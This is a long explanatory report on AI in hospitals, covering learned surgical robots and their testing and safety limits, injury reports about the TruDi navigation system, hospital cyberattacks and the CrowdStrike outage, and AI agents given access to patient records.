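The organs lay outside the body, so nothing bled and no breathing moved the tissue. The team tested the robot with red dye in place of blood, but the dye didn't reproduce the continuous bleeding of a cut artery. Wrist cameras are also often impractical in keyhole surgery, where instruments enter through narrow openings. Breathing is probably the easier problem. An earlier robot, STAR, used infrared cameras to detect it and placed each stitch in the pause between breaths, according to ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery*.

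### From the laboratory bench to live rabbits

A later experiment at Johns Hopkins was less successful. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, trained three other models to cut a tube that already had clips on it. One model, trained only on an artificial gallbladder, succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on the artificial organ but only 3 of 20 on real pig tissue. After the researchers added 700 video clips of gallbladder surgery to its training, it succeeded in 14 of 20. On abnormal specimens, in which the duct and artery had swapped places or tissue still partly covered them, it succeeded in 10 of 20. No model did better on real tissue. Some failures came from approaching the wrong tube, although this happened less often after the extra training.

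These results show how much success depends on whether the test resembles the training. They are consistent with SRT-H's earlier eight out of eight, because SRT-H had trained on real organs. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 780 hours of recordings from more than 50 institutions to broaden the training. Its model averaged 64% success over the 29 steps of a suturing task on animal tissue. On a separate suturing test, it finished the whole sequence in 25% of trials, while the other models never did.

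Some machine-learning systems have now operated inside live animals. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reported that its system had pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in one animal. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) describes a learned model that removed the appendix from live rabbits, using an instrument that cuts tissue with an electric current. The team had trained it on 849 demonstrations that a surgeon performed by hand on four other rabbits, using ordinary instruments with sensors attached.

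The model completed the operation in three of four rabbits, controlling the arms for 15 to 34 seconds each time. The surgeon positioned the instruments beforehand and pressed a key to indicate which stage came next. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped the robot before the model moved it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

Some robots that make the news are operated by people. Shi (2026), in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, describes how surgeons remotely controlled a humanoid robot to remove a pig's gallbladder.

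### AI in a navigation system for sinus surgery

Machine learning was used on human patients earlier, in systems that guide surgeons. One of them is TruDi, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons the position of their instruments inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi included machine learning. The new software identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon.

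*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished in full by Tuoi Tre News, compares the reports that the FDA received before and after AI was added to TruDi. In about three years without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. From late 2021 to November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other problems, roughly nine times as many a year, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

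Both stroke patients sued. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the product. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that somebody was using a TruDi system when a patient was harmed, and that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link with the system or its AI.

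The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that AI caused the injuries. FDA reports are unverified and often lack detail, and several can concern the same incident. The comparison also doesn't account for how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. If they used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation did not change. Tracking an instrument is a separate task from identifying anatomy, so a surgeon could have received a wrong position because of a tracking fault unrelated to machine learning. The two lawsuits are not independent evidence, because the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations.

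A comparison of injuries per operation with the AI functions on and off would be better evidence, as would stored records that let an engineer check the displayed position against the patient's scan. Integra may hold some of this data. Without it, neither the patients' claim nor the company's denial is convincing.

Reuters found similar uncertainty about other products. It counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Researchers found that 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of authorisation, about twice the figure for comparable devices. The FDA had also lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit that helped assess such devices.

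### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers grade surgical robots by how much they do without the surgeon. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied such a scale to every surgical robot the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. The table adds a Level 0 from *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
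|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does everything |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement through the robot |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot carries out specific subtasks under supervision |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot performs whole tasks, and the surgeon can intervene |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot performs a complete procedure with little intervention |
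| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot operates without any human involvement |

*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* classifies 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots, including the da Vinci, as Level 1 and 6% as Level 3. In August 2026, *Surgery 4.0* still described most robotic surgery as Level 1, but it placed several machines in routine use at Level 4: lasers that reshape the eye, robots that mill bone for joint implants and systems that aim radiation at a target in the brain.

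Those machines carry out a programme that the surgeon has approved in advance. Soft tissue is harder for a robot to operate on because it shifts when an instrument touches it, so the robot has to keep adjusting. That is the main reason for using learned models, but learned control of the instruments still seems to be confined to research. SRT-H would be at about Level 2 or 3.

A system's autonomy level is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A laser at Level 4 may be very predictable, while TruDi moves nothing, yet a surgeon who trusts a wrong position shown on its screen can cut an artery.

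### How many successful trials are enough?

Engineers can often calculate the limits of a conventional controller. If an arm can never exceed 20 millimetres a second and always stops within a tenth of a second, it travels at most two millimetres after the command to stop. The result holds for every operation, as long as the motors and brakes work as specified.

There is no such calculation for how a learned model selects a movement. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can list all the images it might receive. Researchers therefore test it on a sample of operations and estimate how often it will fail.

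Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each operation, independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When a large number of operations, *n*, have passed without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 operations without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

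For SRT-H's eight operations, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/8, or 37.5%, but it is imprecise for so few trials. The exact bound is 31%, because a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing eight without a failure. Counting each step separately gives about the same result. Eight operations of 17 steps make 136 successful steps and an upper bound of about 2.2% per step, but a 2.2% risk at each of 17 steps means a failure in almost a third of operations.

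To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the robot would need to complete about 30,000 operations without a failure, nearly 900 times the number of gallbladders used to train it. If it failed once, it would need about 47,000. The target is reasonable because American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, according to the *SRT-H* web page, so one failure in 10,000 would still mean 70 failures a year.

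One objection is that a robot only needs to match surgeons, who are not required to perform 30,000 perfect operations. If surgeons failed at these steps once in 300 operations (an invented figure), about 900 successes in a row would be good evidence that the robot was no worse, and a trial of that size is feasible. But hospitals also judge surgeons by their years of supervised training and by how they explain their decisions, and a software error, unlike a surgeon's mistake, can recur in every hospital that installs the same software.

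The calculation also assumes that the test operations resemble the real ones. That assumption failed for the model that succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on an artificial gallbladder but only 3 of 20 on real tissue. A thousand more trials on the artificial organ would have measured the model's success rate there more precisely, but not its success rate on real tissue. Similarly, trials done before a model is retrained may not reflect how it performs afterward, which complicates the approval of AI devices that change after sale.

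Researchers can run many more trials in simulation, but the results need checking against reality. In 19% of simulated runs, Yee and colleagues' chosen design put too much strain on the point where an instrument enters the body, but it never did so in the rabbits. This simulator overestimated the risk, but another might underestimate it, and only real operations would reveal that.

Simpler tests can give better scores to more dangerous models. Yee and colleagues also measured how closely each version of their model matched the surgeon's recorded movements. As they let training change more of the model's image-processing part, the average error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of unsafe simulated runs rose from 6% to 69%. There were only 16 runs per version, but the difference is too large to be chance. Because the error is averaged over thousands of mostly harmless movements, it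 can fall even when a few movements become dangerous.

SRT-H's self-corrections could provide better evidence than its perfect score in eight operations. The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, which means it made nearly 50 mistakes in total. Researchers could learn much more from the same number of organs if they recorded how close each mistake came to injuring tissue and how long the robot took to correct it.

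### Fixed limits around a learned model

Engineers can surround the model with ordinary software that blocks the most dangerous movements, rather than prove that the model always chooses well. They can analyse this software by conventional methods, whatever the model does.

The rabbit experiment used several such limits. The robot would stop if an instrument's shaft moved more than five millimetres from its entry point. Under the model's control, the shaft never moved more than 0.84 millimetres from that point, and all the readings above five came while a person was steering. The cutting current flowed only if the system was armed, the operator's safety switch allowed it, the jaws were closed, and the model sent a strong enough signal twice in a row.

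Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, built a more flexible filter for a learned surgical model. It surrounds delicate structures with no-go zones and limits how fast an instrument may approach them. In simplified form, the rule is:

maximum speed towards the zone = *k* × distance from the zone

If *k* is 2 per second, an instrument 10 millimetres from the boundary may approach it at up to 20 millimetres a second, and the limit falls to 2 millimetres a second when the instrument is 1 millimetre away. In theory, the instrument never crosses the boundary. The filter changes the model's command only when it is unsafe, and then as little as possible. It also keeps the instrument near positions that occurred in the training data.

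The filter has to predict how the robot will respond to a command, and Hu and colleagues used machine learning for that as well. They allow for prediction errors with a margin based on the errors they measured. But larger errors may be possible, so the guarantee again depends partly on samples. The filter cut violations to nearly zero in simulation and on the da Vinci Research Kit, which is a good result but weaker than the term "safety-guaranteed" in the title implies.

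The filter also needs the artery's position, which may change during surgery. If the camera software mistakes one tube for another, the no-go zone will be in the wrong place and the filter can let the robot cut the wrong tube. Dose limits on a pump can likewise fail to prevent harm if they are based on wrong information.

### Handing control to the surgeon

Every level below 5 relies to some extent on a surgeon who can step in, but transferring control is itself a risk. In the operation on the fourth rabbit, the robot stopped because the surgeon had handed over its left arm in an awkward position, near the limits of its joints. Stopping was the right response, and the surgeon was there to finish the operation.

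Sharing control can also be dangerous. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) points out that combining a person's command with the software's can be unsafe even if each is safe alone. For example, if an instrument is approaching an artery and the surgeon steers left while the software steers right, averaging the two commands sends it straight ahead into the artery. The framework therefore checks the combined command. This reduced the time spent too close to obstacles in simulation and virtual reality, but it was not tested in surgery.

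A surgeon needs time to take back control. The students who steered the Raven II while it was under attack needed up to a second and a half to adapt. The arms in the rabbit experiment could move at up to 50 millimetres a second, so an instrument could travel 75 millimetres in that time. A watching surgeon can therefore prevent the next bad step but usually can't stop a bad movement that has already begun, so fixed limits have to protect the patient during the first second or two.

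It is safer to involve the surgeon before an irreversible step. Yee and colleagues originally wanted software to recognise the stage of the operation, but in rabbits it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so they had the surgeon press a key instead. The keypress was also a useful safeguard, because the robot could not make the cut until the surgeon had judged that it was time.

That judgment depends on how accurately the surgeon sees the operation. In one of the TruDi lawsuits, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records gave no sign that the surgeon knew the carotid artery was near. If that is true, the surgeon had no reason to stop, despite having full control of the instrument.

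## Cyberattacks and failed updates that stopped hospital care

The attacks on pumps and surgical robots described so far took place in laboratories. Attacks that shut down a hospital's ordinary computers happen regularly, and they can harm patients even if every pump and robot keeps working. The attackers usually use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files, and then offer to sell the key needed to read them. John Riggi, who advises the American Hospital Association on cybersecurity, writes in Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* that the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on health care in 2025. The next most attacked sector, critical manufacturing, had 355.

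### New Mexico and New Hampshire, autumn 2026

On Monday, October 26, 2026, employees of the University of New Mexico (UNM) Health System got an alert on their phones telling them to turn off and unplug all desktop computers and take mobile devices off the hospital's Wi-Fi, according to Greig (2026) in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*.

UNM Health limited its intake of new patients from 12:30 to 2:30 p.m., and other health systems in Albuquerque and Santa Fe took them instead. It then restored its systems in phases, but outpatient operations and appointments stopped for the rest of the day (UNM Health Sciences Center, 2026). By that night it had announced that clinics would open as usual on Tuesday, and on Wednesday it said that everything was working again.

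UNM Health receives about 100,000 emergency visits a year, or roughly 23 in an average two hours, which is how long the diversion lasted. Most of those patients could safely go elsewhere. But UNM Health runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, the grade for the most serious injuries. ABC News' *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (2026) pointed out that the diversion left New Mexico with no emergency department able to treat such injuries.

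A new ransomware gang called BYOD claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines. UNM Health replied that the attack had reached only end-user devices, not its core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). Both statements could be true, because the 36,000 machines could all be end-user devices. UNM Health has not said how the intruders got in, and the FBI was still examining the evidence at the end of October.

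The gang then apologised. It said it had not known that the devices were used to help patients and claimed to be offering the decryption keys for free, but it also offered to destroy people's stolen data for $2,500 (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*). UNM Health said it paid no ransom. The apology may well be insincere. But if the gang did learn only afterwards whose computers it had attacked, that weakens the argument that criminals' reluctance to hurt people protects hospitals.

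Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, has had a much longer outage. It detected network problems on the afternoon of November 8 and began diverting ambulances the next day. The emergency department stayed open to people who could get there without an ambulance, and emergency surgery continued. The laboratory prioritized urgent tests and patients already in the building, according to Topping (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*.

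The telephones at Monadnock Community Hospital were down for nearly a week. *Monadnock Community Hospital restores phone network; other systems stay down* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the hospital first thought the outage might last until November 18. It later aimed for November 30 but missed that date too. By December 2, it had restored several smaller programs and was no longer giving a date for the rest, according to *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems* (McLaughlin, 2026).

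| | UNM Health | Monadnock |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance diversion | About two hours | Since November 9, and continuing on December 3 |
| Planned care | Outpatient operations and appointments cancelled for an afternoon | Some operations and appointments cancelled for more than three weeks |
| Recovery | Two days | No date given |
| Reported damage | End-user devices | Servers |
| Published cause | Ransomware gang's claim; route in unknown | "Cyber incident" under federal investigation |

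The difference in damage probably explains much of the difference in recovery time. A hospital can wipe a laptop and reload it from a standard copy in an hour or so, but it has to rebuild a server, restore its data and check that the intruder has not left a way back in. A small hospital also has fewer people to do the work. In October another small hospital, in Falls City, Nebraska, was working on paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026).

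Larger organisations can also be slow to recover. AnMed, a non-profit health system, still had ten facilities closed a week after an attack in the summer. In *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack* (Hughes, 2026), an expert said that long recoveries had become a problem across the industry. UNM Health's two days should therefore not be taken as typical.

### Ordering and giving drugs on paper

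UNM Health has not explained in its public updates how its staff ordered drugs that afternoon, and Monadnock has said only that it is following "downtime procedures". These procedures are much the same in most American hospitals.

During an outage, the physician writes each order on a paper form, and somebody carries it to the pharmacy. A pharmacist checks it by hand, with no software to warn of an allergy or a dangerous drug combination. New orders no longer reach the dispensing cabinet, so the nurse often has to use the cabinet's override to take out the drug. At the bedside, the nurse reads the wristband and the label instead of scanning them, types the rate into the pump, and writes the dose on a paper chart.

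During an outage, staff rely on saved copies of the drug lists to know what a patient was already taking. Hospitals commonly save these copies every few hours to a handful of designated computers that can work without the network. If staff are told to unplug every desktop, they could disable these computers too, unless the hospital has exempted them and told staff so in advance.

The copies can also be out of date. Suppose a hospital saves its lists at 8 a.m., a physician lowers a patient's heparin from 18 to 15 units per kilogram per hour at 11, and the network fails at 12:30. The pump keeps running at the correct rate of 15. But if the patient moves to another ward that afternoon and a nurse sets up a new pump from the saved list, the patient will get 18, which is 20% too much. Nobody has made a mistake, and because 18 is an ordinary dose, the nurse has little reason to question it and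 the pump is unlikely to flag it.

A similar danger arises when the computers come back. Staff have to type days of paper charts into the record, and until they finish, a dose recorded only on paper looks like a missed one, so the next nurse may give it again.

Some of the documented errors happened at Ascension, the hospital chain later involved in the Nashville anaesthetic mix-up. Ransomware disabled the patient records of its roughly 140 hospitals in May 2024, and Ascension took until mid-June to restore them all. Pradhan and Wells (2024) interviewed clinicians for KFF Health News's *Cyberattack Led to Harrowing Lapses at Ascension Hospitals, Clinicians Say*. A nurse in Wichita, Kansas, nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing. Another Wichita nurse almost gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug without the scan she would normally have done.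 A physician in Detroit said that staff mixed up papers and gave a man a narcotic meant for another patient, and the man had to go on a ventilator.

A nurse in Michigan also described a woman with low blood sugar who died after staff waited four hours for laboratory results that never came. These are clinicians' own accounts, some of them anonymous, and they cannot show how often such things happened or how many would have happened anyway. They do show how losing the scanner and the electronic chart can harm patients, because those systems catch the kinds of mistakes the clinicians describe.

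Laboratories seem to be a particular weak point. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 operations, even though none of their own record systems had failed. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. This is probably the clearest official finding so far that links a cyberattack to a patient's death.

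### Deaths among patients already in hospital

A single case rarely shows whether an outage caused a death. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to take her to another city. Many newspapers called hers the first death from ransomware, but prosecutors concluded that she was so ill she would probably have died anyway.

Researchers have therefore looked for a rise in deaths across many attacks. The best-known attempt is *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023), which matches a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with records from Medicare, the government insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Turning ambulances away also changes a hospital's mix of patients, which could distort a comparison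 of death rates, so McGlave and colleagues focused on people who were already in a hospital bed when the attack began.

About three in every 100 such patients normally die in hospital, but during an attack about four did. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

A hospital would be very unlikely to notice this increase in deaths on its own. Of 200 Medicare patients in the hospital on the day of an attack, about eight would be expected to die, compared with about six in normal times. Even without an attack, about a quarter of groups that size would have eight or more deaths by chance.

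The estimate is based on a modest number of attacks and covers only one group of patients, most of them old. An attack may also delay discharges, so that some patients die in hospital instead of at home a few days later. That would raise the count of hospital deaths without raising the total number of deaths. But the estimate leaves out younger patients, people whose ambulances went elsewhere and people whose cancer treatment started late. The true number of deaths could easily be several times as high, though nobody has measured it.

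An earlier study, *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019), found that when the attack spread through English hospitals in 2017, admissions at infected hospitals fell by 6% but deaths did not increase. This conflicts less with the later finding than it seems to, because WannaCry lasted about a week and many hospitals recovered sooner, whereas American attacks have often kept records offline for weeks. Total deaths are also a crude measure, as the example of the 200 patients shows.

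### Patients at the hospital next door

When a cyberattack forces a hospital to divert ambulances, nearby hospitals receive more patients, an effect Riggi calls the "ransomware blast radius". Monadnock's diversion sent more patients to Cheshire Medical Center in Keene, which at first asked ambulance crews to use hospitals in Manchester or Concord when they could. By early December it was asking them to take noncritical patients elsewhere, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026).

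*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared two San Diego emergency departments before, during and after a month-long attack on a neighbouring health system in 2021. Neither department was attacked itself. During the attack, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the median wait went from 21 minutes to 31. The number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47.

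Some of that increase may have been unrelated to the attack, because Americans were returning to emergency departments that spring after avoiding them earlier in the pandemic. But diverted ambulances are a much better explanation for the doubling in stroke cases than returning patients are.

*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes at Untargeted, Adjacent Hospitals* (2024) covers cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals, which treated 21 before the attack and 38 during it. Among patients whose hearts had stopped outside the hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack, then returned to 41% afterwards. The drop is alarming, but the numbers are so small that a difference of two or three survivors would change the percentages a great deal. Longer ambulance journeys, crowded departments and chance could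 all have contributed.

If these findings are right, counting deaths only at the attacked hospital leaves out part of the harm. One hospital's defences would also protect its neighbours, which is an argument for publicly funding defences at small hospitals that cannot pay for them.

### How often do attacks disrupt care?

In November 2026, the Health Management Academy, a membership organisation for leaders of large American health systems, counted 65 disruptions to care since 2022. That is far fewer than the 460 ransomware attacks the FBI counted in one year.

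The FBI's figure covers the whole health sector, including clinics and companies that don't treat patients, and many attackers steal data without stopping any work. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care Delivery Organizations* (Neprash et al., 2022) found that 44% of 374 attacks disrupted care. The study relied on public reports, as most such counts must, so it will have missed some attacks.

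Hospitals are often slow to disclose the cause of an outage. A reporter asked Monadnock twice in the first days whether its outage was cyber-related, but the hospital did not answer, and it told the public on November 16. A count like the Academy's is therefore best read as a minimum. It also counts each disruption as one event, whether the hospital diverted ambulances for two hours or a month.

### Wiping Stryker's computers with its own tool

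Attacks on suppliers can also harm hospitals. On March 11, 2026, intruders erased laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers across Stryker, an American manufacturer of joint implants, surgical robots and defibrillators. Handala, a group backed by Iran, claimed responsibility and said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems. A security expert quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* (2026) advised caution about that number because such groups often exaggerate.

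Stryker (2026) explained in a letter to customers that the intruders had used Microsoft Intune, a legitimate tool that companies use to manage employees' devices. An administrator can use Intune to install software, change security settings, or erase a lost laptop. Devices carry out these commands because Intune is authorized to send them, so anyone who controls an administrator's account can send the same command to all of them. This does not require a malicious program, so antivirus software has no malicious file to find.

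After the cyberattack, Stryker could not process orders normally, and manufacturing and shipping were also disrupted. Sales representatives took orders by hand where they could. Some surgeries that relied on patient-specific products were also affected. On April 9, four weeks after the attack, Stryker reported that manufacturing, ordering and distribution were working again (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*).

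Stryker's medical devices kept working. The company told hospitals in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that Mako, its robot for hip, knee and shoulder operations, is not a connected device. Representatives could carry a patient's plan to the robot on a disc, and staff could plan knee replacements on the robot itself. Stryker's defibrillators also run independently of the company's network.

LIFENET, which ambulance crews use to send patients' data, such as heart tracings, ahead to the hospital, may have been the exception. CNN reported that the attack had apparently disrupted it. Stryker said that it was working normally but that some hospitals and some suppliers of ambulance record software, which it did not name, might have paused their transmissions. Both reports could be accurate, because a paramedic whose tracing does not arrive cannot tell whether the system has failed or the hospital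 has disconnected it.

Disconnecting was a reasonable precaution on the first day, when nobody outside Stryker could know how far the intruders had got. But it risked delaying treatment for heart attacks, because hospitals treat these patients faster when they see the heart tracing before the ambulance arrives. Hospitals can reduce that risk by deciding beforehand which supplier connections they can safely cut and who will telephone the ambulance service.

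### The CrowdStrike update

A faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike, not an attack, caused the largest failure of this kind. CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an intruder. To do this, the software runs in the core of Windows, where a fault stops the whole computer and not just one program. The company sends out new detection rules several times a day.

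At 12:09 a.m. Eastern time on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software. A new rule in the update required the software to examine a 21st piece of data, but the software had been given only 20. It tried to read past the end of the list, which crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the file through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Most crashed again each time they restarted, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to go to them and delete the file by hand.

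Hospitals were vulnerable because many of their computers run all night. Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, cancelled all non-urgent operations and appointments that day.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego (2025) measured the wider effect in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, using internet scans to find hospital services that had stopped responding. Of 2,232 hospital networks, 759 (34%) had some disruption. About a fifth of the failed services supported patients directly, for example by giving staff access to records, and most were back within six hours.

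CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", saying the researchers had not checked whether the hospitals used its software. The objection has some merit, because Microsoft had a separate fault in its cloud services at about the same time, and the 34% may include hospitals with an unrelated problem. But the scans covered only internet-facing services. They would not have detected a nurse's crashed desktop, so they could also have missed hospitals that CrowdStrike did affect. The study did not measure harm to patients.

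### One trusted channel to thousands of machines

The faulty update was a mistake and the attack on Stryker was deliberate, but in both cases a single channel had write access to thousands of computers. The computers carried out the instructions they received because these came from a legitimate source. The authentication missing from B. Braun's pumps would not have helped, since it verifies the sender, and the sender was the one it appeared to be.

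It would help to limit how much one instruction can change before somebody sees the result. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun to release such files in stages and let customers choose when they receive them. The drawback is that a file may contain a new rule to stop an attack already under way, and the other 99% of computers lack that protection while they wait.

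Mass erasure doesn't pose this dilemma, because a company may lose a few laptops a week but almost never needs to wipe 10,000 in a morning. Requiring a second administrator to approve any wipe, and capping how many devices one person can erase in an hour, would therefore cause almost no disruption. The second approval serves the same purpose as ISMP's second practitioner at the dispensing cabinet. An intruder with two administrators' accounts could bypass the approval, but the cap would still apply as long as neither account could raise it.

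Hospitals have similar channels, including the server that sends new drug libraries to the pumps and the central server behind a health system's dispensing cabinets. A hospital can apply the same remedy by trying each new library on one ward first. It also needs spare machines and a way to restore machines without using the channel that failed.

### Attackers who use AI

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illicit resellers. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but of the same kinds, and that good security practice would have prevented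 nearly all the attacks it had seen.

The FBI then warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Riggi had written in August that criminals and hostile states were using AI to find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them.

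The public accounts of the attacks on UNM Health and Monadnock do not mention AI. The timing alone is poor evidence that AI was involved, because ransomware was shutting down hospitals years before these AI tools existed. The attackers who hit Stryker had little need for AI once they controlled Intune.

The British agency's reassurance is also weaker for hospitals than for most organisations, because good security practice includes installing updates promptly and hospitals are slow to update their equipment. That delay was less dangerous when a skilled person needed weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack. Now that attacks take less work, attackers may also find it worthwhile to target a 25-bed hospital that could never pay a large ransom.

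The US government has started to address the second problem. The White House announced Project Lifeline 250 on October 26, the day of the attack in New Mexico and 13 days before Monadnock's outage began. In this six-month pilot, Microsoft, Cisco and other companies will give rural hospitals free security services. The pilot is also meant to find and replace the hospitals' riskiest old devices, and to deliver backup equipment after an attack so that they can keep providing critical care.

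## AI agents that write orders in patient records

Hospitals are giving AI agents their own access to patient records. In late 2026, most of these agents summarise the record or draft something for a clinician to sign. Others act without anyone approving each step, mostly by sending messages and arranging appointments. Vendors call all of them "agents", and sometimes "autonomous", so the name is a poor guide to what the software can change.

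### Reading the record

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced a link between ChatGPT and patient records kept in software from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT answers from the chart. The launch partners named in OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) include UCSF, where the 2013 overdose happened.

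ChatGPT's link to Epic patient records is "currently read-only", according to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*. It cannot update records, place orders or message patients. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account, so ChatGPT can open only the charts that the clinician may open.

OpenAI had physicians rate ChatGPT's answers on 27 kinds of task, and they judged 99.1% of the answers safe. The share judged safe was lowest for reviewing a patient's medication history and drug safety, at 97.9% of 284 tasks (about six unsafe answers), according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026).

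Some products do less than their descriptions suggest. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) reports that Advocate, an American hospital group, is using "autonomous agents handling inpatient pharmacy and infusion chart prep". The pharmacy agent reads the patient's history, drugs and progress notes and writes a summary for the pharmacist who verifies the order, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026). Epic's wording makes it sound as if the software approves drug orders.

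The pharmacist still decides, but the summary affects the check that is most likely to catch a wrong order. If it leaves out a recent fall in kidney function, the pharmacist may approve too high a dose. ECU Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, says that its summarising agent has produced no hallucinations, or invented statements, since it went live. To confirm this, staff would have to compare every summary with the chart, which is the work the agent is supposed to save them. Omissions are also harder to notice than invented statements, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

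### Drafting orders for a signature

In February 2026 Oracle, which owns the record system formerly called Cerner, added order drafting to its AI agent (Oracle, 2026). The agent already listened to appointments and wrote the physician's notes. It can now draft orders for laboratory tests, scans, referrals, and new and refill prescriptions, which the physician reviews and approves, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*.

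The agent also proposes doses based on the patient's history, earlier orders, the hospital's standards and the physician's saved favourites, according to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026). These doses will usually be sensible, but the agent can also copy an old mistake into a new order, much as UCSF's order form kept the unit from the previous entry. Because the agent works from speech, it may also confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", and the physician then has to notice the error in the draft.

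Oracle began selling a version of its Clinical AI Agent for hospital nurses in September. Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*, reports that it turns a nurse's spoken observations into structured entries in the record almost immediately. The agent does not draft orders, but it has write access to the vital signs and fluid measurements on which physicians base orders.

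Epic's assistant for clinicians, Art, drafts notes and prepares other documents for review. *What Epic is signaling for 2026* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Epic also planned for the charting tool to prepare orders, with suggestions based on laboratory results and guidelines. At Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, Art drafts messages that explain test results to patients, and clinicians edit them before they go out (Memorial Hermann, 2026).

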